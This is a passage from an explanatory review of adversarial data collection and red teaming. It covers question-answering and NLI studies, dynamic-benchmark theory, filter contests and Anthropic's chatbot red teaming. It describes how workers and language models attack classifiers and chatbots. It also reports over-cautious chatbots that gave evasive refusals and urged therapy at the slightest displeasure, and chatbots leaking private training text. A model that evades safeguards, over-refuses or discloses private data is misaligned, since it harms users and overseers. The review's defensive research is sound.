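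The researchers measured this overlap with a word-level F1 score. If the worker highlights "New York City" and the model answers "New York", precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 80 percent. A score above 40 percent counted as a win for the model.

Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions against each of three target models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. BiDAF is an older design that lacks BERT's initial training on a large body of text. All three models had been trained on SQuAD, a large standard dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages.

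| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's F1 on SQuAD | 77.5% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Workers' attempts that beat it | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Average time for a task of up to five questions | 552 seconds | 722 seconds | 686 seconds |
| Questions that at least one of three checkers could answer | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| A checker's F1 on the final test questions | 78.5% | 76.9% | 73.7% |

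Questions that beat a stronger model were also harder for people. If no checker could answer a question, the researchers removed it from the test sets but left it in the training data.

They also retrained each target model on the same data from a different random starting point. By design, the original BERT had answered none of its test questions exactly right, but the retrained copies got 19 percent of them right. Some of the workers' successes had therefore depended on quirks of a single training run. The ANLI project had used several copies of RoBERTa for this reason.

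The main experiment trained models on 10,000 questions from one source at a time. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores:

| Training questions | SQuAD | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8% | 53.8% | 34.0% | 22.1% | 62.8% |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 80.0% | 64.3% | 51.5% | 39.9% | 66.9% |
| Written to beat BERT | 75.1% | 60.7% | 49.8% | 38.8% | 63.6% |
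| Written to beat RoBERTa | 72.1% | 57.1% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 61.6% |

Training RoBERTa on questions that beat the weak BiDAF model reduced its weaknesses almost as much as training it on questions that beat RoBERTa. Adversarial data can therefore stay useful after a better model replaces the target. RoBERTa also scored higher on Natural Questions, a non-adversarial set of real search queries, after training on the BiDAF questions than after training on the SQuAD questions, although the SQuAD result varied by about three points between training runs.

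RoBERTa did worse on SQuAD when its training data had been collected against a stronger model. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the questions became less like ordinary ones, or that models learn poorly from data designed to beat them. BiDAF, for example, scored 11.6 percent on questions of the kind that had beaten it after training on other such questions, compared with 15.7 percent after training on SQuAD.

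Mixing the two kinds of data removed the loss. RoBERTa scored 86.3 percent on SQuAD when trained on the full SQuAD training set, and 86.5 percent when the researchers added the 10,000 questions written to beat it. Its score on the hardest adversarial test rose from 26.7 to 45.9 percent.

The comparison with SQuAD matched the passages and the number of questions, but different workers had written the SQuAD questions years earlier. Differences in pay, instructions or skill may therefore have affected the results.

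### Assigning the writers at random

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, solved this problem by randomly assigning 741 Mechanical Turk workers to three groups. One group wrote questions meant to fool BERT, another wrote questions meant to fool ELECTRA (a related model), and the third wrote questions with no model to fool. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article.

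Workers earned 75 cents for writing five questions about a passage. Those trying to fool a model received another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, which could double their pay. The collection took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

The researchers then built three datasets of about 11,300 training questions each. For each passage, the first dataset included whichever of the five questions had fooled BERT. The second included the same number chosen at random from those five, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and the third included the same number from the group without a model. Comparing the datasets separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

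The next table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa after training on each dataset. The first three tests come from *Beat the AI*, and the others are eight of the 12 outside datasets in the study. The last row is a simple average over all 12 outside datasets.

| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same workers | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 32.2% | 31.6% | 23.4% |
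| Written to beat BERT | 42.5% | 43.6% | 32.1% |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 61.9% | 63.4% | 55.0% |
| DROP (often needs arithmetic) | 46.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| School reading exams | 41.4% | 45.3% | 43.3% |
| Natural Questions | 56.6% | 62.6% | 61.7% |
| SQuAD | 77.6% | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Biomedical questions | 51.0% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
| News articles | 50.7% | 56.1% | 61.9% |
| School textbooks | 35.1% | 39.3% | 46.1% |
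| Trivia | 45.9% | 52.5% | 58.3% |
| **Average of the 12 outside datasets** | **51.0%** | **55.6%** | **57.5%** |

Training on adversarial data clearly helped on adversarial tests, even those that other workers had written for other target models. It usually hurt on the 12 outside datasets. On 11 of them, models trained on standard questions scored higher than models trained on questions that fooled BERT, and on nine they scored higher than models trained on the random selection. The one clear exception was DROP, which had also been built using a target model.

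Mixing helped here too, but less than in *Beat the AI*. RoBERTa averaged about 59 percent on the outside datasets after training only on the 23,100 older questions that the study started from. Adding the random adversarial questions raised the average to 60.3 percent, and adding standard questions raised it to 61.4 percent. Adding only questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 55.8 percent.

### Why successful attacks taught the model less

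Surprisingly, the questions that fooled BERT made worse training data than a random selection of questions by the same people. One possible reason is that more of their answers were labeled incorrectly, as is likely in any collection of a model's apparent errors. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, although the researchers threw out everything by a writer who failed too many of these checks.

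The 40 percent rule can also credit a worker with fooling the model when the model was right. If the worker highlights nine words and the model gives only the two that matter, precision is 100 percent and recall is 22 percent. F1 is then 36 percent, which is below the cutoff.

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe their experience as annotators writing 100 questions for a Dynabench contest that used the same rule. The model tended to give short answers, so one tactic was to ask for fuller ones. When they asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot, for example, it answered only "South Pacific Ocean", while they had highlighted "a mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean". Under the 40 percent rule, that answer would still count as a win for the model, since three of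 the nine words match and F1 is 50 percent.

Under the rule, some questions that fooled the model did not count as successes. When Romero Diaz and colleagues asked what a film producer was working on, the model answered *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, although the passage said it was a sequel to that film. The system accepted the answer because most of the words matched. They counted ten such cases in their 100 questions. They considered many of their successful questions unnatural and probably of little use in practice. An annotator working alone needed almost 26 minutes for each success.

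Trying to fool BERT also changed what people asked about. In samples of 1,130 questions, 13 percent of the standard ones began with "when", compared with 4 percent of those that fooled BERT. The share that began with "what" rose from 37 to 52 percent. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus learned not to ask about them. A new model trained only on questions that fooled BERT then has few examples involving dates to learn from.

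*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), a study of chatbots, had the opposite result. It used a language model to generate 1,000 prompts for each of a set of harmful behaviours. One chatbot was trained on the 16 prompts most likely to draw the harmful answer from an undefended model, and another on the 16 least likely to. When the two were compared at the same level of compliance, so that neither could gain by refusing more, the first was robust to 78 percent of attacks and the second to 39 percent.

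The two findings are compatible. In the chatbot study, the researchers fixed the harmful answer in advance, so selecting successful prompts did not favour annotator mistakes. They also measured resistance to attacks, which adversarial questions had improved in the trial by Kaushik and colleagues too.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, so they could not test the main expected benefit of the loop, which is that retraining the model after each round leads annotators to new weaknesses. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

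To make the experiment affordable, the researchers limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books, including a biography of Michael Faraday and a report on yellow fever experiments. Workers wrote sentences that either followed from a paragraph or did not. One group had no model to fool. Another tried to fool the same RoBERTa model throughout, and a third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round.

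At least three other workers labelled each sentence without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and the researchers kept the sentence only if four of the five agreed.

For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 examples about the same ten paragraphs. They tried to make the examples difficult but had no model to fool. After the team removed 21 examples that too many crowd workers got wrong, the workers agreed with the labels 93.2 percent of the time.

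Standard data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but its benefit soon levelled off. By the end, the model trained on the updated-target group's sentences made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. It reached 84.4 percent accuracy, which implies roughly 79 percent for standard data. The model trained on the fixed-target group's sentences scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

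| | No model | Fixed target | Updated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences kept after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Different words used | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the sentence | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of ALBERT, a newer model, after training | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The adversarial sentences were more varied and contained fewer clues to their labels. Having any model to fool was enough to reduce those clues, but only the group with the updated target wrote increasingly complex sentences over the rounds. The adversarial data was also useful for ALBERT, which no one had tried to fool, although the advantage over standard data was smaller than for RoBERTa.

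An adversarial sentence cost about twice as much to collect as a standard one. Wallace and colleagues argue that it was still better value because, after a point, even many more standard sentences helped little.

The test may have somewhat favoured adversarial data, because three members of the team wrote 680 of the 1,000 examples and deliberately looked for difficult ones. The researchers found the same pattern on a second test of held-back sentences from all three groups, but two of those groups had been trying to fool a model.

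### Why both studies can be right

Wallace and colleagues suggest that Kaushik and colleagues stopped too early. The randomised trial had more training examples in total, so the number of examples cannot explain the different results, but it had far fewer per passage. Its 11,330 questions covered 3,412 passages, or about three per passage, while the 20 rounds ended with almost 700 sentences per passage. Even after four rounds, when standard data still gave better results, each passage had up to 220. If adversarial data outperforms standard data only after people have covered the simple questions about a text, the randomised trial was far from that point.

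Retraining the target model explains only part of the difference. Data collected against a fixed target also eventually overtook standard data, so collecting more attacks can be enough without retraining.

The tests differed even more. The experts in the 20-round study wrote test examples about the same ten paragraphs that the models had trained on. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on biomedical texts, news and trivia, and found that adversarial data lowered accuracy on this unfamiliar material. Wallace and colleagues also tried other texts, using MultiNLI and HANS, a test that catches models relying on shared words. Models trained on each of the three kinds of data were about as accurate as the starting model, which had trained on none of the new data.

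Machine-written contrast examples have the same limit. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) reports error rates for six kinds of label change in NLI. Training on contrast examples reduced the average from 16.8 to 9.4 percent on the original contrast set, but only from 15.0 to 12.1 percent on a new one.

The most useful experiment would combine the two designs, with many rounds over thousands of passages and a randomly assigned control group. It would be expensive at the prices these groups paid, because covering 3,412 passages would take more than a million sentences if each passage needed several hundred.

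### A theory of when progress stalls

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) model the loop mathematically, which lets them study any number of rounds. They assume that in every round the developers find a classifier with an error rate of at most *ε* on the current training data, and the annotators then find every kind of text that it gets wrong. The next training set is an equal mixture of the original data and the errors from each earlier round. After the last round, all the classifiers vote on each text.

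If *ε* is zero, three rounds are enough to classify every text correctly. No classifier repeats an earlier one's mistake, so at most one of the three is wrong about any text, and the other two outvote it.

Three rounds still help a great deal when *ε* is small. Suppose *ε* is 1 percent and the original data represents all the texts of interest.

1. The first classifier gets at most 1 percent of texts wrong.
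2. Those errors make up half of the second classifier's training data. It can get 1 percent of the whole mixture wrong, and therefore at most 2 percent of the first one's errors. The two are both wrong on at most 2 percent of 1 percent of texts, or 0.02 percent.
3. Each earlier set of errors makes up a third of the third classifier's data, so it can get at most 3 percent of each set wrong. It shares at most 0.03 percent with the first classifier. The second can be wrong on up to 2 percent of all texts, so the third shares at most 0.06 percent with it.

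The vote is wrong only if at least two classifiers misclassify the same text, which can happen for at most 0.11 percent of texts. In general, the limit is 11*ε*², where *ε* is the original error rate.

After that, further rounds may not reduce the error. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the mixture or the votes, there are cases in which the error stays at or above *ε*²/8. This is because the classifier can forget earlier corrections. Once the mixture has 20 equal parts, each part makes up only 5 percent of it, so a classifier with an allowed error rate of 5 percent could get every text in one part wrong, repeating mistakes that an earlier round had corrected.

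Wrong labels make the problem worse. No classifier can learn random labels, so annotators keep finding the same texts and adding them to the data. If the share of texts with random labels exceeds *ε*, those texts can come to make up a substantial part of the training mixture. The calculation for ANLI showed the same problem in a single round, and here it builds up over several rounds.

Shirali and colleagues also describe a design that runs three such three-round sequences one after another and combines their votes. This reduces the error to the order of *ε*³, but takes nine rounds of collection and more coordination.

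The theory shows only that progress can stall. To see how often it does, the researchers simulated the loop on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Instead of using human annotators, the program gave more weight to the examples that the latest model got wrong. The researchers removed the examples that a base model got wrong, so a perfect score was possible, but the average error levelled off above zero on both datasets. Runs that performed badly at the start tended to keep performing badly.

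The theorem assumes that annotators find every error in each of its three rounds, while a real round of 550 sentences reveals only a few. The continued gains after the third round in the study by Wallace and colleagues therefore do not contradict the theory. Real projects also usually deploy the latest model alone, but the limit of 11*ε*² applies only when all the models vote.

### Are adversarial tests fair?

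Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to using adversarial data in tests, which is a separate question from whether it is good for training. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, they argue that collecting examples that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

One of their concerns is that such a test can reward a model for being different instead of better. Suppose that a target model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the organisers turn those 100 into a test:

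| Model | Errors on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 100-question test |
|---|---|---|
| The target model | 100 | 0% |
| A model that makes half of the same errors and no others | 50 | 50% |
| A model that makes 100 entirely different errors | 100 | 100% |

The last model is no better than the target but gets a perfect score, because the test leaves out the questions it would fail. Bowman and Dahl point out that a developer could aim for this, for instance by avoiding the target model's training data.

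The test also omits skills the target model has already mastered, so it won't show if a later model is worse at them.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models to measure how much the choice of target model matters, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Paying people to write examples to fool each model would have been too expensive, so they filtered four existing test sets instead. For each target model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the texts and removed the examples that these classifiers usually got right.

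Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45 percent after the test was filtered with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which one was used as the filter. Nearly every model dropped several places when the test was filtered with a model of its own type, and none rose. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since small differences can reorder models that all score between 35 and 45 percent.

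Filtering with stronger models also left more examples that the original annotators had disagreed on. These may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and a single accuracy score can't distinguish between these cases. Phang and colleagues note that filtering with several models at once could make the test fairer to each but wouldn't solve this problem.

The only tests written by people that they had were ANLI and the questions from *Beat the AI*, so their conclusions about such tests are more tentative. RoBERTa scored well below chance on ANLI's second and third rounds, where it had been the target, while most other models were close to chance. Stronger models still tended to do better on both collections, which suggests that human attacks distort rankings less than filtering does.

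*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a collection of questions chosen because they draw biased answers from chatbots. When the researchers varied how strongly a question had to do so to be included, the ranking of the models barely changed. However, they did not vary the model used to select the questions, which was the source of the trouble in the earlier study.

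Kiela and colleagues defend adversarial testing by arguing that average performance is less interesting than the worst case when people rely on a system for something important. This is a good reason to look for failures, particularly in a content filter whose opponents adapt to it, but a weaker reason to rank models by their scores on examples that one of them got wrong. Using several target models and adding standard data, as Dynabench's makers recommend, addresses part of that problem.

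Bowman and Dahl would rather have larger tests with more reliable labels, but these are expensive. They calculate that detecting an improvement from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about 100 times as many examples as detecting one from 80 to 81 percent. Creating 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. They think regular contests that measure how hard it is to fool each of several systems could also be useful. People attack every system directly in these contests, so no system is tested on examples built from another's mistakes.

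Selecting test items that models fail is still common. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models scored too high to be told apart. It grouped the tasks by simulated setting and kept the ten settings that were hardest for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using three models from different companies makes the test less dependent on any one model's weaknesses, but the test may still understate how those three compare with models not used in the selection.

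## 2020 to 2026: From breaking filters to red teaming chatbots

In 2019, Dinan and colleagues paid people to write offensive messages that a filter would pass. The following year, Emily Dinan and Jason Weston, another member of that group, worked with others at Facebook on a contest in which people had to get a chatbot to produce the offensive messages. Organised attempts to make an AI system misbehave, so that its developers can measure and fix the failures, are usually called red teaming.

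Some red-teaming projects clearly grew out of the contests against classifiers, because they share authors with those contests, reuse their data or cite them as a model. Others use much the same methods but cite different earlier work.

### Provoking a chatbot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) call the new method Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and present it in a diagram as a variant of the 2019 contest.

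Paid workers chatted with one of several chatbots and tried to provoke an unsafe reply while keeping the conversation natural. Each conversation had 14 messages, starting with the worker's. After each reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and guessed how many people would find it unsafe, choosing among almost nobody, fewer than 10 percent, fewer than half, and more than half. Three other people then checked the labels.

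This produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40 percent of the messages were offensive. The chatbots wrote a third of those and the workers wrote the rest, since many workers tried to provoke the chatbot by being offensive. Xu and colleagues revised the instructions to steer workers away from open profanity, which existing filters already caught. After that, workers wrote fewer offensive messages and got more unsafe replies.

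Workers were also more likely to get an unsafe reply later in a conversation. According to the paper's statistical model, each further message raised the odds by about 15 percent, so they were more than five times as high at the end of a conversation as at the chatbot's first reply. Xu and colleagues think workers were learning the weaknesses of the particular chatbot they were talking to. Some of the rise may have happened simply because these chatbots often copied what workers had said, and conversations could be quite hostile later on.

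The researchers used the conversations to train a new filter. The table shows its F1 score for offensive messages on four test sets. All three filters are the same size, and their training data includes the Wikipedia comments and the messages from 2019.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Standard messages from 2019 | Adversarial messages from 2019 | Attacks on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
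| Older data only | 84.8% | 95.1% | 85.9% | 60.7% |
| Plus the new data, last message only | 83.3% | 93.5% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| Plus the new data, with the conversation | 83.3% | 93.6% | 83.9% | 80.8% |

The new data raised the filter's score on attacks against chatbots by 20 points and lowered its other scores by 1.5 to 2 points. Most of the gain remained when the filter received only the last message, so it learned more from the attacks than from the surrounding conversation.

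Xu and colleagues then put several filters in front of BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot. When a filter flagged a message from either side, BlenderBot changed the subject to a random safe topic, such as the singer Gary Numan. People judged its replies in 180 conversations held back for testing. The last column shows how often it changed the subject in normal chats, a rough measure of false alarms.

| Filter | Safe replies under attack | Changes of subject in normal chat |
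|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| The 2019 filter | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| New filter, older data | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Larger filter, older data and automatically labelled messages | 83.9% | 0.3% |
| Larger filter, older data and attacks on chatbots | 94.4% | 0.3% |

In 2019, training on attacks had raised the number of false alarms, but here the filter trained on attacks caught more harmful messages and rarely interrupted a normal chat. One likely reason is that about 60 percent of the new messages were harmless, including some of the chatbots' replies to provocations. The workers were looking for only one kind of error, but people labelled every message, so the training data also included harmless text from the middle of hostile conversations. In 2019, all the harmless examples had been friendly small talk from another dataset. The evidence for this explanation is weak, though, because the filter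 trained with automatically labelled messages interrupted just as rarely without having seen any attacks on chatbots.

The 94.4 percent figure may also be too favourable because the workers wrote the test messages for other chatbots, and nobody attacked the new system to look for its own weaknesses.

Anyone who copies the chatbot can leave out a separate filter, so Xu and colleagues also trained BlenderBot itself to change the subject, using examples that their classifiers had picked out. Without a filter, it then gave safe replies 76 to 78 percent of the time, which was better than before but worse than with the same classifiers used as filters.

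### Twice as long to find a failure

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was interested in systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) name Dinan and colleagues' contest as the closest precedent for their method. They also cite Adversarial NLI, Dynabench and the 20-round study by Wallace and colleagues.

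The researchers used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model trained on fan fiction was given three sentences of a story and generated a fourth, which was not supposed to injure any of the characters. A classifier rejected continuations that seemed to contain an injury, and attackers tried to find injuries that it missed.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote stories that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as very unlikely to contain one. GPT-3 paraphrased these stories to produce more. In the last stage, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. After each stage, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, removing some of the original examples to keep the total the same.

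Contractors were supposed to submit a story only if they believed it contained an injury. But when other people labelled the 1,492 handwritten training examples, they found an injury in just 46 percent. The other stories, which at least one person had mistaken for harmful, stayed in the training data as harmless examples.

To measure progress, Ziegler and colleagues timed the attacks:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three stages |
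|---|---|---|
| Average time per success without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time per success with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after training, with or without the tool. For attacks without the tool, the 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. In the main comparison with the tool, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier every day without saying which, and two other people checked each success.

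Time is a useful measure here because ordinary failures were rare. In a random sample of 100,033 stories, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. At that rate, a person would have to read about 50,000 random stories to find one miss. The sample was also far too small to show whether adversarial training had made such misses rarer.

The classifier was so accurate on ordinary stories partly because Ziegler and colleagues set a very strict threshold. A strict filter can ruin the output, for example by rejecting every exciting continuation, so they had people compare filtered and unfiltered continuations of the same story. The score was the share of comparisons that the filtered continuation won, with a tie counting as half a win, so 50 percent meant that filtering had not reduced quality. They chose the strictest threshold at which they could be confident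 that the score would stay above 48 percent. In a final check with 5,000 stories per classifier, the scores were between 49.2 and 49.6 percent.

At these thresholds, the classifiers rejected about a quarter of all harmless continuations. This hardly affected quality because the language model could write another sentence, up to 100 times. False alarms usually do more harm in other settings. A forum can't replace a blocked comment with a similar one, and a person whose harmless question a chatbot refuses gets no answer.

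The false alarm rate was 25.5 percent before adversarial training and 24.5 percent after it. The project did better in this respect than the 2019 contest, perhaps because the attacks included harmless stories. The much larger set of ordinary stories, which still made up almost 90 percent of the training data, may also have helped.

A contractor with the tool could still beat the final classifier in under half an hour. The contractors' successes against it seemed milder, with injuries that the story only implied, but this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. When members of the team attacked the classifiers, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had. The time per success therefore depends on the attackers' skill as well as the classifier.

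### No label to correct

Redwood's attackers were still trying to fool a classifier, and a classifier's mistakes are easy to define and repair. A story either contains an injury or doesn't, and the developers can add a misclassified story to the training data with the right label.

A chatbot can answer the same message in many acceptable and unacceptable ways, and it may answer well one time and badly the next. A reply may be harmful only because of something said several turns earlier. Because some harmful replies are much worse than others, the checkers have to decide how bad a reply is, which leaves more room for disagreement than choosing a label.

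A chatbot is also harder to repair than a classifier, because a harmful reply has no label to correct. Developers need either an example of a better reply or a way to train the chatbot on which replies are better. Xu and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by training a separate filter. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used the attacks to train the chatbot itself.

### Choosing the worse of two replies

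*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used the attacks in training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), by many of the same people, covers the contest itself. Ganguli and colleagues name the work of Xu and colleagues as one of the two outside projects most similar to theirs. They followed its task design in giving workers a short list of example topics, and they also cite the "build, break, and fix" approach from the 2019 filter contest run by Dinan and colleagues. Bai and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's models on the conversations that Xu and colleagues had released.

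Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 workers, who carried out 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. The researchers asked workers to get the chatbot "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", but left them to decide what counted as "harmful". They also asked workers to avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per conversation and describe their plan beforehand. Most conversations had up to four turns. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

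At each turn, the chatbot gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Having two replies made failures easier to find. Suppose each reply independently has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. A worker who sees two replies in each of four turns then has a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of seeing at least one harmful reply. With one reply per turn, the chance would be 34 percent.

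The choices also showed which of two replies people considered worse. Anthropic used them to train a preference model, a second model that gives every reply a score. If reply A has a score of *a* and reply B a score of *b*, the predicted probability that people will prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being preferred, and a reply that leads by two points has an 88 percent probability. For the attacks, "preferred" means "found less harmful". Workers had picked the more harmful reply, so the other one counted as preferred.

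Workers attacked four types of chatbot, each in three sizes. They did not know which one they were talking to.

| Type of chatbot | How it chose its replies | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model with one sample conversation to imitate | 5,152 |
| Prompted | The same with 14 sample conversations in which the assistant is helpful, honest and harmless | 21,957 |
| Best of 16 | The prompted model wrote 16 replies and showed the two that the preference model rated least harmful | 3,981 |
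| Reinforcement learning | Training rewarded the chatbot for replies that the preference model scored highly | 7,871 |

There are so many attacks on the largest prompted chatbot because they supplied the training data for judging harm. The last two types of model depend on that data, so workers who attacked them were attacking models built using earlier attacks, as in the loop for classifiers.

The best-of-16 chatbots were the hardest to attack at every size, though Ganguli and colleagues note that these chatbots often stayed harmless by being evasive. The prompted chatbots were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This was surprising because the sample conversations used to prompt them had reduced toxic output in earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts. Those prompts may have been easier to withstand than a person who keeps trying, which is a good reason to test with live attackers.

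The paper's main finding is that chatbots trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger. The preference model's scores support this, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The scores are weaker evidence than the ratings because these chatbots had been trained to raise those same scores.

Neither measure is very reliable. Three reviewers rated how successful the attacks were in 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among them and the original worker, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. For the contrast examples in GAHD, where annotators only had to confirm a label, a similar measure was 0.89. Some workers also asked for dangerous technical instructions, and those without the relevant knowledge could not tell whether the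 answer would work.

About 50 people carried out 80 percent of the attacks, and some used templates, as the hate speech annotators had done before Vidgen and colleagues banned the practice. Nobody asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. The researchers themselves found a class of successful attacks that does not appear in the data.

### How the choices encouraged evasive answers

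Bai and colleagues collected a second set of comparisons for ordinary requests, in which workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful reply. They gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 from red teaming. The two sets conflicted because the reply that is best at avoiding harm is often the least useful one. A preference model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, but models trained on both did reasonably well on each.

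Earlier in Bai and colleagues' project, many of the chatbots gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive. Some recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the chatbots too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A chatbot can score very well on a red-teaming message with a short refusal, so it only has to learn which requests look harmful, which is much easier than learning to be helpful.

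They also blame their own instructions, which told workers to pick the more harmful reply. Picking either the worse reply or the better one would have ranked the pair, but the conversation also continued from the reply the worker picked. If one reply went along with a harmful plan and the other explained why the plan was a bad idea, the worker picked the first, and the second was dropped from the conversation. By the third or fourth turn, the chatbot had usually been misbehaving for some time, and neither of its next two replies was likely to be a good example.

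Bai and colleagues write that, as a result, the data "only tells models what *not* to do". They would have liked the chatbot to act as a "hostage negotiator" that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. Their data contained few examples of this after the first turn.

Bai and colleagues had already tried something like asking workers to pick the better reply. In early versions of the task, workers had to provoke harmful replies and then pick the least harmful one, but some found this confusing and picked the wrong reply. The researchers instead reduced the model's evasiveness by including more helpfulness prompts in the training, and they advised others to collect conversations that move in a better direction.

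The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it by training two otherwise identical chatbots on the two kinds of choice. The evasive answers may also come from a gap in the data. One group of workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and the other tried to get harmful answers, but neither was asked to write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A chatbot could therefore do well on both sets of requests by refusing those on sensitive subjects.

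The project repeated the loop only for helpfulness. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly once a week and had workers talk to the new versions. This added 22,000 comparisons of helpful replies and none from red teaming.

### Language models as attackers

Paying people to attack chatbots is expensive. Ganguli and colleagues spent at least $60,000 on workers alone. They also warned people about upsetting material and let reviewers skip it. Later in 2022, Anthropic replaced part of this human work with AI. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method that starts with a chatbot trained only on people's choices of the more helpful reply, then uses an AI model for feedback about harm.

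*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model can also write the attacks. These attacks revealed groups of people whom a chatbot discussed in offensive ways, and they got it to disclose personal information and private text from its training data. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the method built on the conversations of Xu and colleagues, which links automated red teaming to the filter contests as well. Ethan Perez later worked on the Anthropic study.

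Ganguli and colleagues planned to compare human and automated attackers. A careful comparison of this kind appeared in October 2026 in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, by Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, although its target was a text classifier and not a chatbot. The classifier distinguished true accounts of personal experiences from invented ones with 78 percent accuracy.

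Each attacker received one account that the classifier had labelled correctly and with high confidence. Attackers had to rewrite the account so that the label flipped, without changing its meaning or making it much longer or shorter. They could try up to ten times, and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt. The researchers recruited 330 people and ran 330 attacks with Llama 3.3, the best of three freely available language models they had tried.

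Other people then judged whether the rewritten accounts still fitted a summary of the original. The language model's versions fitted about as well as the originals, but the human versions fitted less well. Pfründer and colleagues therefore removed the 70 lowest-rated human attacks, almost a quarter of those that had passed the earlier checks. This left 223 human attacks and 278 by the language model.

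| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Made a true account look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Made an invented account look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Average attempts to reach the best result, true accounts | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Average attempts to reach the best result, invented accounts | 4.2 | 2.4 |

The classifier labelled 48 percent of the accounts correctly after the human attacks and 46 percent after the automated ones, so the two were about equally effective overall. But people succeeded equally often in both directions, while almost all of the language model's successes were in one direction. An analysis of the wording suggests that people used specific signs of lying, while the language model made general changes that the classifier took for signs of truth.

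If this also happens with content filters, a collection written by a language model could turn out one-sided even when the organisers ask for both kinds of error. They would notice only if they counted the successes in each direction. Nobody has shown that it does happen with content filters, and a newer language model or more detailed instructions might remove the difference. People may also understand insults better than they understand the signs of lying. Pfründer and colleagues cite their own field's research on attacks against text and image classifiers, and they did not retrain the classifier. Their study therefore resembles one step of the loop but belongs to a separate line of work.

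### OpenAI's automated loop and its human testers

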